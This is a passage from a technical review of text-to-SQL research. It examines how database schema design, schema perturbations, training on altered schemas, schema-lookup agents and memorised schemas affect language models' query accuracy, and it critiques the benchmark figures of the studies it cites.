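Zheng, Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten other models in *Evaluating LLMs in Database Scenarios* (2026). GPT-4o scored 19.25%, 18.00% and 20.50% on the three schemas. Seven of the ten models did best on the third schema, and eight did worst on the second, which needs the most joins. The differences are again small (2.5 points between GPT-4o's best and worst scores), but their direction is more consistent than in the original study.

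Zheng and colleagues call the third schema the most normalised but attribute its better results to merged tables, and these claims can't both be right. The queries are a better guide to what changed. They became shorter, used fewer joins and no longer needed UNION.

### Designing schemas for language models

If joins lower accuracy and merged tables cause miscounts, one option is to have the model write its query for an imaginary merged table. *UNJOIN* (Ganesan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) lists every column of the database under a single table, with names such as `patient.Diagnosis` and `laboratory.ALB`. The model writes a query for this table, then translates it into one for the real schema, adding the joins. The database itself doesn't change, so it gains no repeated rows.

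They tested this on 443 Spider questions that need more than one table. GPT-4o answered 63% to 68% of them correctly with four standard prompting methods and 76% with the imaginary table. For the other two models, the gain over the best standard prompt was only two to three points. Two specialised text-to-SQL systems also reached about 76% with GPT-4o. The method also corrects misspelled table and column names afterwards, which may account for some of the gain.

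Ganesan and colleagues attribute the result to training data, which contains more single-table queries than multi-table ones. This is plausible, but they don't test it. The result could also come from splitting a hard task into two steps, which often helps a model regardless of what the steps are.

Another option is to change the schema that the model sees. Zhang, Miao and Wang argue that database designers should treat ease of use by language models as a goal alongside the traditional ones, such as storing each fact once. Their method leaves the stored tables alone and adds views on top of them. It has three parts, which they test separately and together:

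- **Ready-made joins.** A program finds groups of tables that past queries often join. A language model then writes a view that joins each group, and the system offers the relevant views along with the original tables.
- **Smaller prompts.** The system shows the model only the groups of tables that seem relevant, with past questions about those groups as examples.
- **Clearer names.** A language model gives tables and columns more descriptive names. In BIRD's financial database, for instance, the column A2 becomes `district_name`.

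To make the test harder, they combined the 11 databases of BIRD's development set into one schema with 75 tables, and 19 of Spider's into one with 78. They also left out BIRD's hints. They used half of the questions, with their reference queries, as the record of past queries and tested on the other half. The models without the new schema also saw examples from that record, so the comparison isolates the effect of the new schema fairly well. The table gives execution accuracy in percent for the simplest system they tested.

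| Model | Combined benchmark | Original schema | Ready-made joins only | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | BIRD | 49.8 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | BIRD | 48.1 | 48.0 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BIRD | 52.8 | 55.5 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Spider | 79.5 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Spider | 80.5 | 80.5 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Spider | 81.7 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

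Gemini's gain on BIRD is the largest in the table. Of 767 questions, 74 became correct and 42 became wrong. This difference is unlikely to be chance, though picking the largest of many comparisons makes a chance result more likely. Ready-made joins alone raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by almost three points on each benchmark but did not raise Gemini's.

If the views help by sparing the model difficult joins, they should mainly repair join errors. Zhang, Miao and Wang checked this for GPT-5.4 mini on Spider. Of its 92 wrong answers with the original schema, 27 had errors in the joins. The views repaired 9 of those 27 and 15 of the other 65. The repair rate is higher for join errors (33% against 23%), but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. The views must also have made about ten correct answers wrong, since the net gain was only 14 questions.

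Most of the 42 losses on BIRD came from removing a table that the question needed or from offering the wrong view. The paper also prints two examples in which new names supposedly misled a model, but the reference queries in both look wrong, so the examples are weak evidence on whether descriptive names do harm. One question asks about the district with the second-highest number of crimes in 1995. The model ranked the districts by their 1995 crime counts, while the reference query ranks them by the number of accounts with a 1995 date. The other question asks for a customer's nationality, but the reference query returns a column called `Segment`.

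The team considered a single view that joins every table but rejected it because it gives wrong answers even to simple questions. In BIRD's chemistry database, the table `connected` records the links between atoms, and the question "How many connections does the atom 19 have?" needs only that table. The correct query returns 498. A query that also joins the bond and molecule tables returns 377, because an ordinary join drops the 121 connections that have no matching row in one of those tables.

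A left join would keep those connections, but it would also add incomplete rows to the answers to other questions. Whoever builds the view has to decide which rows belong in it, a decision that the models in Kohita's synthetic tests had to guess. The semantic layers that Dave and colleagues describe fix such decisions in advance by defining each measure and limiting which joins and filters a query may use.

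## The same data under many equivalent schemas

A model's accuracy can stay the same after a schema change even if it now gets different questions right. This could have happened with GPT-4o, whose score hardly varied across the three football schemas that Zheng and colleagues tested. In *Same Data, Different Schemas*, Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande compared the answers themselves. They stored one set of facts under ten schemas, asked 15 questions under each, and counted how often two schemas led to the same answer.

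The comparison needs no reference queries, so it avoids the errors people make when rewriting them for a new schema. Without reference queries, however, it cannot show which of two differing answers is right.

### From one conceptual model to ten schemas

The team started from an entity-relationship model, which describes the kinds of things in a domain and the links between them but not how to arrange them in tables. The first domain is a social media platform, where some kinds of things are subtypes of others. A streamer is a kind of creator, a creator is a kind of account, and a live stream is a kind of live content.

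A designer who turns this model into tables has to decide how to store the subtypes. The correct query for "How many verified streamers are there?" depends on that decision (the names here are simpler than the paper's):

| Design | Tables | Correct query |
|---|---|---|
| One table for all accounts | `account`, with a `type` column | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM account WHERE type = 'Streamer' AND verified` |
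| One table per kind, each with only its own columns | `account`, `creator` and `streamer`, which share an ID | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM streamer AS s JOIN creator AS c ON c.id = s.id WHERE c.verified` |
| A complete table for each specific kind | `streamer`, which also has the columns of creators and accounts | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM streamer WHERE verified` |

The second choice is how to store attributes with several values, such as the video qualities in which a stream is available. The designer can give each quality a row in a separate table, or put the whole list in one cell, which PostgreSQL allows although it breaks first normal form. Finding the streams available in 1080p takes a join in the first case and a search inside a list in the second.

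The third choice is how to record relationships. Each live stream has one streamer as its host, so the streams table can have a `host_id` column, or a separate table can pair streams with hosts. When each record on either side can be linked to many on the other, as with subscribers and the creators they follow, almost every design uses a linking table.

These choices can combine into a very large number of schemas, and the team picked ten. Some use the same choice throughout, and others mix choices, as real databases do. A program then generated one set of accounts, streams, channels and tags and stored it under all ten schemas.

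*Schema Independent Relational Learning* (2015) formally defines when two schemas represent the same data. They are information equivalent if a mapping can convert any database under one into a database under the other, and back again, without losing anything. This definition covers only the stored data, so a model that receives the CREATE TABLE statements without any rows may learn less from one equivalent schema than from another.

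### The agreement scores

The prompt in this test contained only the CREATE TABLE statements, the question and some instructions. The team told the models to return as few columns as possible, usually just an ID, because otherwise their choice of columns varied so much that few answers matched. A program ran the queries, sorted the returned rows and converted every value to text before comparing results.

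With $R_{i,q}$ for the result under schema *i* on question *q*, average agreement is the share of matches over the 45 pairs of schemas and 15 questions:

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{45 \times 15}\sum_{i<j}\,\sum_{q=1}^{15}\mathbb{1}(R_{i,q} = R_{j,q})$$

The team repeated the test on a second domain, a retailer with products, customers, orders and employees. The table gives average agreement in percent.

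| Model | Social media | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6 | 88.7 |
| Claude | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT | 43.62 | 69.33 |
| DeepSeek | 33.85 | 47.4 |

The social media figures are for Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5 and an unspecified DeepSeek model. For retail, the team used newer models, of which it names only GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It attributes the higher retail scores to both the newer models and less ambiguous questions. Since the domain changed too, we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed.

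In a second retail run, the prompt also contained the entity-relationship model and a description of how the designer had turned it into tables, for instance that all subtypes shared one table. Disagreement fell from an average of about 28% across the four models to about 10% overall. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from missing information about what the tables represented. The run doesn't show whether the entity-relationship model or the description of how it became tables helped more, and the team notes that the entity-relationship model is rarely available in practice.

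All four models still had trouble with a question about which clothing items are paired with the most accessories. The top item had five accessories under one schema and four under another.

### Where the answers differ

One of the ten schemas stores live streams in the same table as other live content. Only streams have a host, so the other rows have an empty `host_id`. With a few invented rows, the table looks like this:

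`live_content`

| id | type | host_id |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LiveStream | 7 |
| 2 | LiveStream | 7 |
| 3 | LiveStream | 9 |
| 4 | LiveContent | NULL |
| 5 | LiveContent | NULL |
| 6 | LiveContent | NULL |

The question asks for the 50 streamers who have hosted the most live streams. A query for this might be:

```sql
SELECT host_id
FROM live_content
GROUP BY host_id
ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC
LIMIT 50;
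```

This query would be correct if the table contained only live streams. Here the three rows without a host form the largest group, so the top streamer is NULL, SQL's marker for an empty cell. The query needs the condition `type = 'LiveStream'`. Gemini left out this condition on the full data, where the top streamer was NULL with 2,000 streams.

Claude left out the same filter when it counted the clips derived from each live stream. Its answer had about 2,000 extra rows, which matches the number of rows without a host in Gemini's answer. As with the miscounts in Kohita's merged tables, the models may have filled in a counting template, or they may have read the schema and missed a detail, here the `type` column.

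The prompt in this test had no sample rows, so it showed a `type` column but not how the database spells its values, and even a careful reader could not always have written the filter correctly. The paper reports that some queries searched for "clip" when the data contains "Clip", and it classifies these errors as unrelated to the schema. But if clips have their own table, the query doesn't need to filter by type. Some of these errors therefore do depend on the schema, and they reflect missing information more than misreading of the schema.

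People also leave out such filters. Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, found reference queries in Spider that omit a condition such as `PetType = 'dog'` on the assumption that every row meets it. Such a query can return the right answer on the benchmark's database but a wrong one if the table also contains cats. A model trained on these queries may learn to treat the filter as optional.

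Another error involved a subtype. The question was how often consumers had viewed each creator's content. One of the mixed schemas has a table for streamers but none for creators, who are rows in the accounts table. The model's query joined the streamers table, so it left out every creator who doesn't stream and returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843. The model may have chosen the table that most resembled "creators", much as the older parsers relied on matching words.

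Claude's count of clips per stream also differed between two schemas that keep live streams separate. In one, a separate table pairs each clip with its source stream. Claude counted the rows of that table, so its answer left out streams with no clips. With the other schema, it used a left join and listed those streams with a count of zero. As with the unmatched rows in Kohita's tests, the question is ambiguous about which is right, though the word "each" favours including the zeros.

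A few failures were unrelated to the schema, such as a query that sorted by `COUNT()` with no argument, which PostgreSQL rejects. GPT wrote the most invalid queries and Claude wrote none.

### Agreement is not correctness

If a model gives the same wrong answer under all ten schemas, its agreement is 100%. In the other direction, agreement falls much faster than accuracy. Suppose the ten answers to one question form groups of identical answers with sizes $n_1, n_2, \ldots$ The agreement on that question is

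$$\frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k - 1)}{10 \times 9}$$

If nine of the ten answers are identical, agreement is 72/90, or 80%. If seven are identical and the other three differ from everything else, it is 47%, and with six identical and four different it is 33%. Gemini's 81.6% on the social media questions is roughly what one odd answer in ten would produce, and DeepSeek's 33.85% is close to what four in ten would produce. If the largest group of identical answers is usually right, the models were more accurate than their agreement scores suggest, but the team had no correct answers to check against.

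The formula also seems to count two failed queries as a match. It subtracts failed queries when comparing a schema with itself, but not when comparing two different schemas. If the team's program follows the printed formula, GPT's score is a little too high, since GPT had the most failures. Two queries that search for a misspelled value and find nothing would also count as a match.

Kanchinadam and colleagues conclude that schemas that clearly separate kinds of thing produce more agreement than schemas with merged tables. Their measure is not well suited to ranking schemas, because a schema's average depends on how many of the other nine resemble it. Two of the ten schemas give every subtype and every multi-valued attribute its own table and differ mainly in how they record some relationships, which partly explains their high agreement. An unusual schema can have a low average even if the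 answers under it are correct.

GPT's results on the social media questions don't fit the conclusion either. Two of the schemas with merged tables had relatively high agreement, and one of the lowest agreement rates was for a schema that the team lists as easier because it gives relationships their own tables.

The measure can still be useful without a reference query. The team suggests storing a database under several schemas, asking the model the same question under each, and treating different answers as a warning. This would catch the NULL streamer mistake, but not a mistake that the model repeats under every schema.

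### Ties and zero counts

Seven of the 15 social media questions ask for the 50 creators, streamers, channels or tags with the most of something, without a rule for breaking ties. If 30 creators own at least four channels and 100 own exactly three, a query that returns 50 creators has to leave out 80 of those 100, and two correct queries can leave out different ones. One of the seven also doesn't make clear how to rank the creators. It asks for the top 50 creators whose content has three or more tags, which could mean those with the most such content or the most popular creators among those who have any.

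Ties affect ordinary benchmarks as well. Pourreza and Rafiei found that 20% to 23% of the development queries in Spider, BIRD and a variant of Spider could return different rows depending on how the database orders or groups ties. They rewrote many of the reference queries to remove this uncertainty, mostly by returning every tied row, and scored the new versions against the old ones. On Spider, they changed 206 of 1,034 queries and the rewritten set scored 92.3%, so about 80 of the 206 gave a different result, although both versions are reasonable answers to the question.

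Another seven social media questions ask for a count for each creator, stream, subscriber, account, streamer or channel, but don't specify whether to include those with a count of zero. Only one of the 15 questions has neither problem.

Neither problem made agreement impossible, since Gemini's results agreed almost perfectly across the ten schemas on four of the top-50 questions and three of the "each" questions. The tied rows may have come out in the same order because every schema held the same data, or because Gemini sorted ties by ID. It is unclear how much ties and zeros lowered the other models' scores.

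The retail questions are much more precise. All seven that ask for a top three or top five include a rule for ties, although some of these rules use last names, which customers can share. Many of the questions list the columns to return, and one explicitly asks for all departments with at least one employee. The retail scores are therefore better evidence that the schema has an effect. Even on these questions, the answers differed in 11% of comparisons for Gemini, 31% for GPT-5.4 and 53% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

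### Repeated runs on one schema

A model can also write different queries from the same prompt, so results would differ between some pairs of schemas even if the schema had no effect. Kanchinadam and colleagues ran each prompt once. Their charts include each schema's agreement with itself, but this compares each result with itself, so it only shows which queries failed to run.

One of their examples suggests that chance matters. The question was which subscribers follow creators who own more than one channel. Two of the ten schemas have identical structures for the three tables needed to answer it. DeepSeek answered correctly under the first. Under the second, it added up the channels of all the creators a subscriber follows, so it wrongly included subscribers who follow two creators with one channel each. Differences in the other tables in the prompt may also have had some influence.

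Anavi, Aisenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, give a rough idea of how much results can vary between runs when the schema stays the same. They ran GPT-4.1 100 times on each question and marked each result correct or incorrect. A question's consistency is the share of correct results or the share of incorrect results, whichever is larger. Average consistency was 95.3% on 83 finance questions from BIRD, 84.1% on 25 questions about one company's own database, and 93.5% on 19 questions about another's.

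If a question's consistency is *c*, two random runs get the same mark with probability $c^2 + (1-c)^2$. Given the average consistencies, two runs would get different marks in at most about 9% of cases on the BIRD questions and 27% on the less consistent company database. The answers themselves could differ more often, since two different wrong answers get the same mark.

Gemini's 18% disagreement on the social media questions is within that range, so random variation could explain much of it. Random variation is much less likely to explain the 56% for GPT or the 66% for DeepSeek. The comparison is rough because the models, prompts and questions differed. Running each prompt twice under every schema would give a proper baseline to subtract.

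The order of the tables in the prompt may also matter. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, reordering the tables and columns often changed GPT-5-mini's usual query form. Ten different schemas inevitably present their tables in different orders, so order probably explains part of the disagreement that Kanchinadam and colleagues measured.

### Why merged tables help in some tests and hurt in others

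Kohita's synthetic tests and the football schemas of Fürst and colleagues gave some evidence that models do better when queries need fewer joins, but Kanchinadam and colleagues found that merged tables caused errors. These findings are compatible because "merging" refers to two different operations.

Merging the hospital's `patient` and `laboratory` tables put their columns side by side, which removed a join. Merging live streams with other live content puts rows for different kinds of content in one table, so a question about streams needs a filter that it didn't need when streams had their own table.

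| | Linked tables merged | Subtypes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Example | `patient` and `laboratory` | Live streams and other live content |
| One row represents | One patient's test | One item of any kind |
| Easier questions | Those that need columns from both tables | Those about all kinds at once |
| New requirement | Removing repeated rows in some counts | A filter on the type |
| Error if the model misses it | It counts one patient several times | It counts items of the wrong kind |

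Merging subtypes can also remove a join. With one table per kind, the query for verified streamers joins `streamer` to `creator`, while with a single table of accounts it needs only a condition on `type`. The single table is worse for a model that overlooks details, because a forgotten filter usually doesn't produce an error, whereas a forgotten join often does. If the query leaves out the `creator` table, the database reports that `streamer` has no column called `verified`, and a system that reruns failed queries would catch the mistake. If it leaves out the type condition, the database counts every verified creator and returns a plausible number, so the same system would miss the mistake.

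Zhang, Miao and Wang added ready-made joins as views, which is the first kind of merging, so their gains are not evidence that merging subtypes helps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and all three of their changes, accuracy on the combined BIRD databases improved slightly more for questions that need a join than for those that don't. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points on BIRD's card game database, which has wide tables and relatively few joins to remove. Both results are consistent with the benefit coming from avoiding joins, but the system also renamed columns and left out tables, so the views may not be responsible for either.

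The evidence against merged subtypes is mostly a handful of printed errors, since low agreement alone doesn't show which schema caused the mistake. Some of those errors are clear, because NULL can't be the top streamer under any reading of the question. A database designer could prevent that error by adding a view called `live_streams` that applies the type filter. A query that counts the view's rows by host would then be correct.

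## Training and prompting models to follow the schema

Adding a view can prevent some errors, but people who run a text-to-SQL system often can't change the database. They can instead train the model on altered schemas or change what it receives with each question. If the model then scores higher on altered schemas, it may have learned to work out the query from the schema, or it may only have memorised templates for the tested alterations. The best way to tell is to test it on a kind of alteration that was left out of the training.

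### Extra training on restructured schemas

Li and colleagues added about 1,700 restructured examples to Spider's training set, one for every five originals. They did this once with SQL-changing examples and once with SQL-preserving ones. The table shows exact match accuracy (%) on the development questions, with the original schemas and after SQL-changing perturbations.

| Test schemas | Training data | RAT-SQL | LGESQL | T5 | T5 with PICARD |
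|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Spider only | 69.83 | 70.57 | 59.09 | 67.60 |
| Original | With SQL-changing examples | 70.12 | 69.89 | 58.22 | 67.70 |
| Original | With SQL-preserving examples | 70.38 | 70.05 | 58.99 | 66.73 |
| Changed | Spider only | 44.68 | 45.10 | 24.76 | 26.98 |
| Changed | With SQL-changing examples | 67.21 | 67.57 | 51.64 | 58.68 |
| Changed | With SQL-preserving examples | 45.23 | 45.17 | 23.98 | 26.40 |

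Training with SQL-changing examples raised RAT-SQL's score on the changed schemas by 22.5 points, while SQL-preserving examples raised it by half a point. After the same correction for unaltered duplicates as before, RAT-SQL's score on the items that were actually restructured rose from 32% to 66%, and T5's rose from 7% to 48%.

The SQL-preserving examples serve as a control. They added as much data and as many unfamiliar schemas, so neither explains the gain. A parser that infers the query's form from the question alone gets every SQL-preserving example right, so training on those examples does not correct this habit. The SQL-changing examples pair a question from the original training set with a new schema and a new query, so no rule based on the question alone can fit both the original and the new version.

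The retrained RAT-SQL does seem to use the schema. It answered about 70% of the development questions correctly on the original schemas and 66% on the restructured ones, so it must have answered at least 36% correctly on both, with a different query for each schema. The test databases were also absent from its training data.

The parser may still have learned something narrower than how to read a schema, because the same program made the training and test schemas with the same four transformations. It could have learned, for instance, to use a distinct count whenever it sees one of the program's long names for merged tables. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap between the extra training data and the test makes the improvement larger. Training on three of the transformations and testing on the fourth would show how much of the gain depends on that overlap.

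Neither kind of extra data changed any score on the original schemas by more than a point. The retrained parser therefore scores about the same on Spider's ordinary test as one that fails on most restructured schemas. Li and colleagues explain that the original test questions rarely need a pattern that the original training set lacks.

### Training on many kinds of change

In EvoSchema, Zhang and colleagues trained four open models on BIRD's 9,426 original training examples and altered copies covering nine kinds of schema change, about 72,700 examples in total. The table compares execution accuracy, in percent, after training on only the original schemas and after training on both the original and altered schemas.

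| Test schema | Code Llama | Mistral | Llama 3 | SQLCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58 → 57 | 59 → 58 | 55 → 51 | 58 → 58 |
| Columns added | 57 → 55 | 56 → 56 | 52 → 49 | 55 → 57 |
| Columns removed | 59 → 57 | 60 → 58 | 56 → 53 | 60 → 58 |
| Columns renamed | 54 → 52 | 55 → 54 | 49 → 47 | 56 → 55 |
| Columns split | 41 → 62 | 35 → 54 | 38 → 49 | 43 → 67 |
| Tables added | 40 → 58 | 39 → 58 | 37 → 52 | 40 → 57 |
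| Tables renamed | 56 → 55 | 55 → 56 | 52 → 50 | 56 → 55 |
| Tables split | 38 → 46 | 36 → 48 | 40 → 41 | 43 → 49 |
| Tables merged | 43 → 45 | 45 → 46 | 42 → 44 | 47 → 46 |

Code Llama gained 18 points on added tables, which brought it back to its score on the original schemas. It gained 8 points on split tables and 2 on merged tables, but lost a point or two on the original schemas and the simple column changes. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of about four points across all the tests. Half of that gain comes from the split-column test, which has only 37 questions.

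They attribute the small losses to noise from the extra data. In one example, the retrained model added an unrequested condition that limited a query to transactions numbered 1 to 1,000. Some of the noise may come from faulty training queries, because people checked the split and merged tables only in the test data. This could also be why the gains were much smaller on split and merged tables than on added ones.

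Zhang and colleagues conclude that the retrained models are more robust than GPT-4. The retrained models mostly score higher, but robustness is measured by how much a score falls when the schema changes. Code Llama still dropped 11 points between the original schemas and the split tables, while GPT-4 did not drop.

### Do the gains carry over to other changes?

The team then trained Code Llama with one group of changes left out. The table shows table match in percent.

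| Test schema | Trained on original schemas only | Column changes added | Table changes added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.77 | 90.80 | 90.04 | 90.73 |
| Columns renamed | 85.28 | 85.38 | 84.57 | 85.35 |
| Tables added | 57.88 | 58.94 | 88.57 | 88.95 |
| Tables split | 71.99 | 73.28 | 79.05 | 80.71 |
| Tables merged | 85.29 | 87.87 | 86.83 | 88.72 |

Training on about 28,000 examples with altered columns improved table match on added tables by only one point. Many of those examples contained new columns that the query didn't need, but training on them did not teach the model to ignore irrelevant tables.

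The run in which the team added only irrelevant tables to the training prompts also tests transfer. It restored the score on added tables but lowered the score on split tables. In these experiments, a model improved greatly on a table change only after training on that same change. This suggests that the training corrected particular habits and did not give the model a general ability to read schemas.

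The corrections did work on unfamiliar databases, since none of BIRD's test databases appear in its training set. Choosing the relevant tables from a list is also part of reading a schema, even if the model learned to do it for only one kind of list.

The schema changes in the training and test sets came from the same process, as they did for Li and colleagues. For instance, GPT-4 split and merged the tables for both sets. A model that has seen thousands of these splits may have learned how GPT-4 splits tables, which might be quite different from how a human designer would do it.

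Split columns are the exception, because Claude 3.5 made the training examples and people made the test examples. After training on only 140 split-column examples, Code Llama improved from 41% to 62% on the test examples, a promising but small gain of eight questions out of 37. Both sets also split the same kinds of column.

### Examples, pruning and emphasis in the prompt

Prompting costs less than retraining and works with models that only their developers can train. Zhang and colleagues compared two prompting methods with their own training method, again on human-judged samples. The first gave GPT-4 three randomly chosen examples, each with a question, an altered schema and the correct query. The second was the pruning already described, in which GPT-4o used a method from the CHESS system to shorten the schema for Code Llama. The table gives the percentage of queries that the judges accepted.

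| Schema | GPT-4 | GPT-4, three examples | Code Llama | Code Llama, pruned schema | Code Llama, trained on changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 | 58 | 65 | 63 | 64 |
| Columns renamed | 57 | 56 | 57 | 62 | 57 |
| Columns split | 46 | 59 | 41 | 49 | 62 |
| Tables added | 56 | 55 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
| Tables split | 57 | 53 | 48 | 53 | 60 |
| Tables merged | 55 | 57 | 54 | 53 | 58 |
| Average, all ten tests | 58 | 58 | 57 | 59 | 62 |

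The three examples made no difference on average. They clearly helped only with split columns, where GPT-4 answered five more of the 37 questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that three examples can cover the few ways of splitting a name or a date but not the many ways of rearranging tables. This fits Kohita's finding that five examples helped a great deal with synthetic questions of only six types.

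Pruning helped most with added tables, but the model still tends to join every table, so it will presumably join any unneeded ones that pruning leaves in. If pruning removes a needed column, the model can't recover it. Zhang and colleagues saw this with merged columns and tables, although the losses were only a question or two.

Training on the schema changes had the best average score. The team found that its lead over the three-example prompt, the pruned schema and ordinary training was statistically significant, but they list no significance result for its four-point lead over plain GPT-4.

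*Solid-SQL* gives the main model the full schema and tells it which parts to focus on, which avoids the risk of pruning too much. With Llama 3 70B and three example queries, this instruction raised execution accuracy from 78.5% to 81.7% on Spider and from 66.9% to 73.8% on Spider-Syn. The gain was probably larger on Spider-Syn because synonyms make the relevant parts of the schema harder to identify, and the instruction already points them out.

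Liu and colleagues also trained on the kind of change that the test contains, using reworded questions to train the smaller model that does the selecting. Ordinary training on schema linking raised that model's accuracy at choosing columns on Spider-Syn from 59.9% to 82.4%, and the reworded questions added only another 1.9 points.

### General improvements and robustness

Papers on newer training methods also report better scores on altered schemas. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains models to write out their reasoning and then to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones. The second step raised scores on all but a few of the tests in Dr.Spider, which includes renamed and replaced columns. However, a higher score on altered schemas is weak evidence of robustness, because a model that gets better at SQL in general will improve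 on both the original and the altered schemas.

The drop between the original and altered scores is more informative, and it remains large. *VCoT-SQL* (2026) trains one model to write queries and another to check them. Its best version averaged 87.1% on Dr.Spider's original questions and 78.3% on the altered ones. For all three base models tested, changes to the database caused larger drops than changes to the question.

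### Agents that look up the schema

Some systems require the model to look up the schema itself. *TRUST-SQL* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained small agents that start with only the question. The agent first queries the database for its tables and columns. It must then list the ones it intends to use, write and run a query, and submit the final version.

When Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model tested without further training, could explore and then answer directly, 26.4% of its failures came from tables or columns that do not exist. Making it run its query before submitting cut this share to 14.2%, and also making it list tables and columns cut it to 2.8%. This is good evidence that a required step in the prompt can stop a model from writing names from memory or by guesswork. However, the model still often chose the wrong real tables or columns, and the number of queries with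 the right schema parts but faulty logic rose from 268 to 330.

The team then trained the agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. A correct result earned the largest reward. The agent earned a further reward if its list contained exactly the tables and columns in the reference query, but only when its final answer was also correct. The further reward discourages needless joins, because the agent loses it by listing even one extra table. On BIRD, accuracy was 64.5% with this reward and 60.9% without it. When the agent could earn it even with a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 52.7% and the agent spent more steps exploring.

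After training, the 4-billion-parameter agent scored 64.9% on BIRD when it had to find the schema and 64.8% when it received the whole schema at the start, so it was evidently good at finding what it needed. The untrained model scored 29.3% and 46.3% in the same two settings.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a new shortcut. When the team skipped the initial training on worked examples, the agent learned to request every table and column in its first step, which in effect turned the test into the ordinary one with the full schema in the prompt. The agent scored 59.9%.

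Jian and colleagues mention changing databases as a reason for their design, but their robustness tests alter the questions, not the schemas. On Spider-Syn, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 75.4% whether or not it was given the schema at the start. An agent that looks up the schema for every question should cope well with renaming, because it sees the current names. A restructured schema is a harder test, because the agent could fetch the right names and still put them into the usual query template.

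Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, measured the effects of database access and training separately. The model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, always received a detailed schema with sample values. With tools, it could also run queries, summarise a column and search for stored values. The table gives execution accuracy on BIRD's development set.

| | No tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.69% | 71.71% |
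| After reinforcement learning | 70.14% | 73.66% |

Training added about half a point without the tools and two points with them, so most of what the model learned was how to use the tools. The team also excluded database output from the training objective so that the model would not learn to reproduce the contents of the training databases. This removes one route to memorisation, but it does not erase anything Gemma had already memorised about BIRD.

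Before training and without tools, the model correctly answered 74.89% of the questions labelled challenging and 69.30% of those labelled simple, which may be a sign of such stored knowledge. A model that works out each query should do better on the simple ones. Contamination could explain the difference, but so could faulty reference queries or unreliable difficulty labels. Repeating the comparison on altered schemas would settle the question.

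### Storing a schema on purpose

Memorising a schema can be an advantage if a system serves only one database and that database rarely changes, because a long schema in the prompt makes every request slower and more expensive. Kobayashi, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Read Once (YORO)*, trained models to store the contents of a database, so the prompt no longer needs the schema. This shortened the input by 66% to 98%. Accuracy was similar to that of ordinary systems on three benchmarks and considerably better on large databases.

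*Schema on the Inside* uses a small model that recalls its schema from an ID to write queries for a cricket statistics app. The model's prompts have fewer than 100 tokens, whereas the system it replaced gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash a 17,000-token prompt containing the schema and detailed instructions. On 30,000 real questions, 98.4% of the small model's queries ran without an error, compared with 95.6% of Gemini's. Of the queries that ran, a language model judged 92.5% of the small model's and 89.4% of Gemini's to be correct. Multiplying the two figures for each model gives about 91% correct overall for the small model and 85% for Gemini.

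The comparison doesn't show that remembering a schema works better than reading it, because the small model had trained on 230,000 question-and-query examples about cricket, while Gemini had only its prompt. A fairer test would give the same trained model the full schema. The small model was still cheaper and more accurate on the questions users asked.

Another approach is to store past queries outside the model. *MEM-SQL* keeps verified queries as templates, reusable pieces and notes on which columns correspond to which terms. When a new question is similar enough to stored ones, the model writes its query from this memory and consults the schema only if the memory seems insufficient. In a test on 1,600 questions derived from 823 stored queries, average accuracy across six models rose from 37.1% without the memory to 50.0% with it, and the models answered 95.4% of the questions without consulting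 the schema.

This strategy is much like the template system that Finegan-Dollak and colleagues built in 2018 to expose a weakness in benchmarks. It is useful here because people do ask similar questions about the same database, but it has the same limits. With the memory, the models correctly answered 88.2% of questions that only reworded an old one, but 14.8% of those that needed an old calculation inside a new query structure. Queries that failed to run made up 10.8% of the wrong answers from memory, compared with 3.2% for another memory system that always received the schema.

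### When the stored schema goes out of date

A model may have memorised the hospital's schema, or a system may have stored the query for low albumin levels. If the hospital then renames ALB to `albumin`, the old query at least fails visibly, and a system that checks its queries against the database can try to repair it.

A schema change is more dangerous when the old query still runs. Suppose the hospital starts recording new results in a table called `lab_result` and keeps `laboratory` as an archive. The old query still returns patients 1 and 3, whose low results date from 1996, and misses every patient tested since the change. The user can't tell from the output that the answer is out of date.

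*MEM-SQL* would probably make this mistake, because it decides whether to consult the schema based on how well the question matches its memory. The question is the same after the change, so it matches just as well. The new query would also pass the system's check that it runs. *MEM-SQL* notes that its benchmark does not include schema changes and that its memory stays fixed during the tests, so the size of the problem is unknown.

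A model that stores the schema in its weights can't read a changed schema from its prompt, because the prompt no longer includes one. *Schema on the Inside* acknowledges that a significant schema change would require another round of training. That would take new correct queries for most of the 230,000 examples, as well as another 15,000 examples that teach the schema itself. The approach suits the cricket app because the app's schema doesn't change.

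Training on an old schema may do little harm if the prompt contains the current one. In EvoSchema's test on databases that also appeared in training, renaming columns lowered Code Llama's column match by about two percentage points, from 79.54% to 77.45%. On unfamiliar databases, the same change lowered it by about four. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the model was biased towards the names it had trained on. However, the model had seen fewer than 150 examples per database on average, and one trained on more than 200,000 examples of a single schema might be much more likely to keep using the old names.

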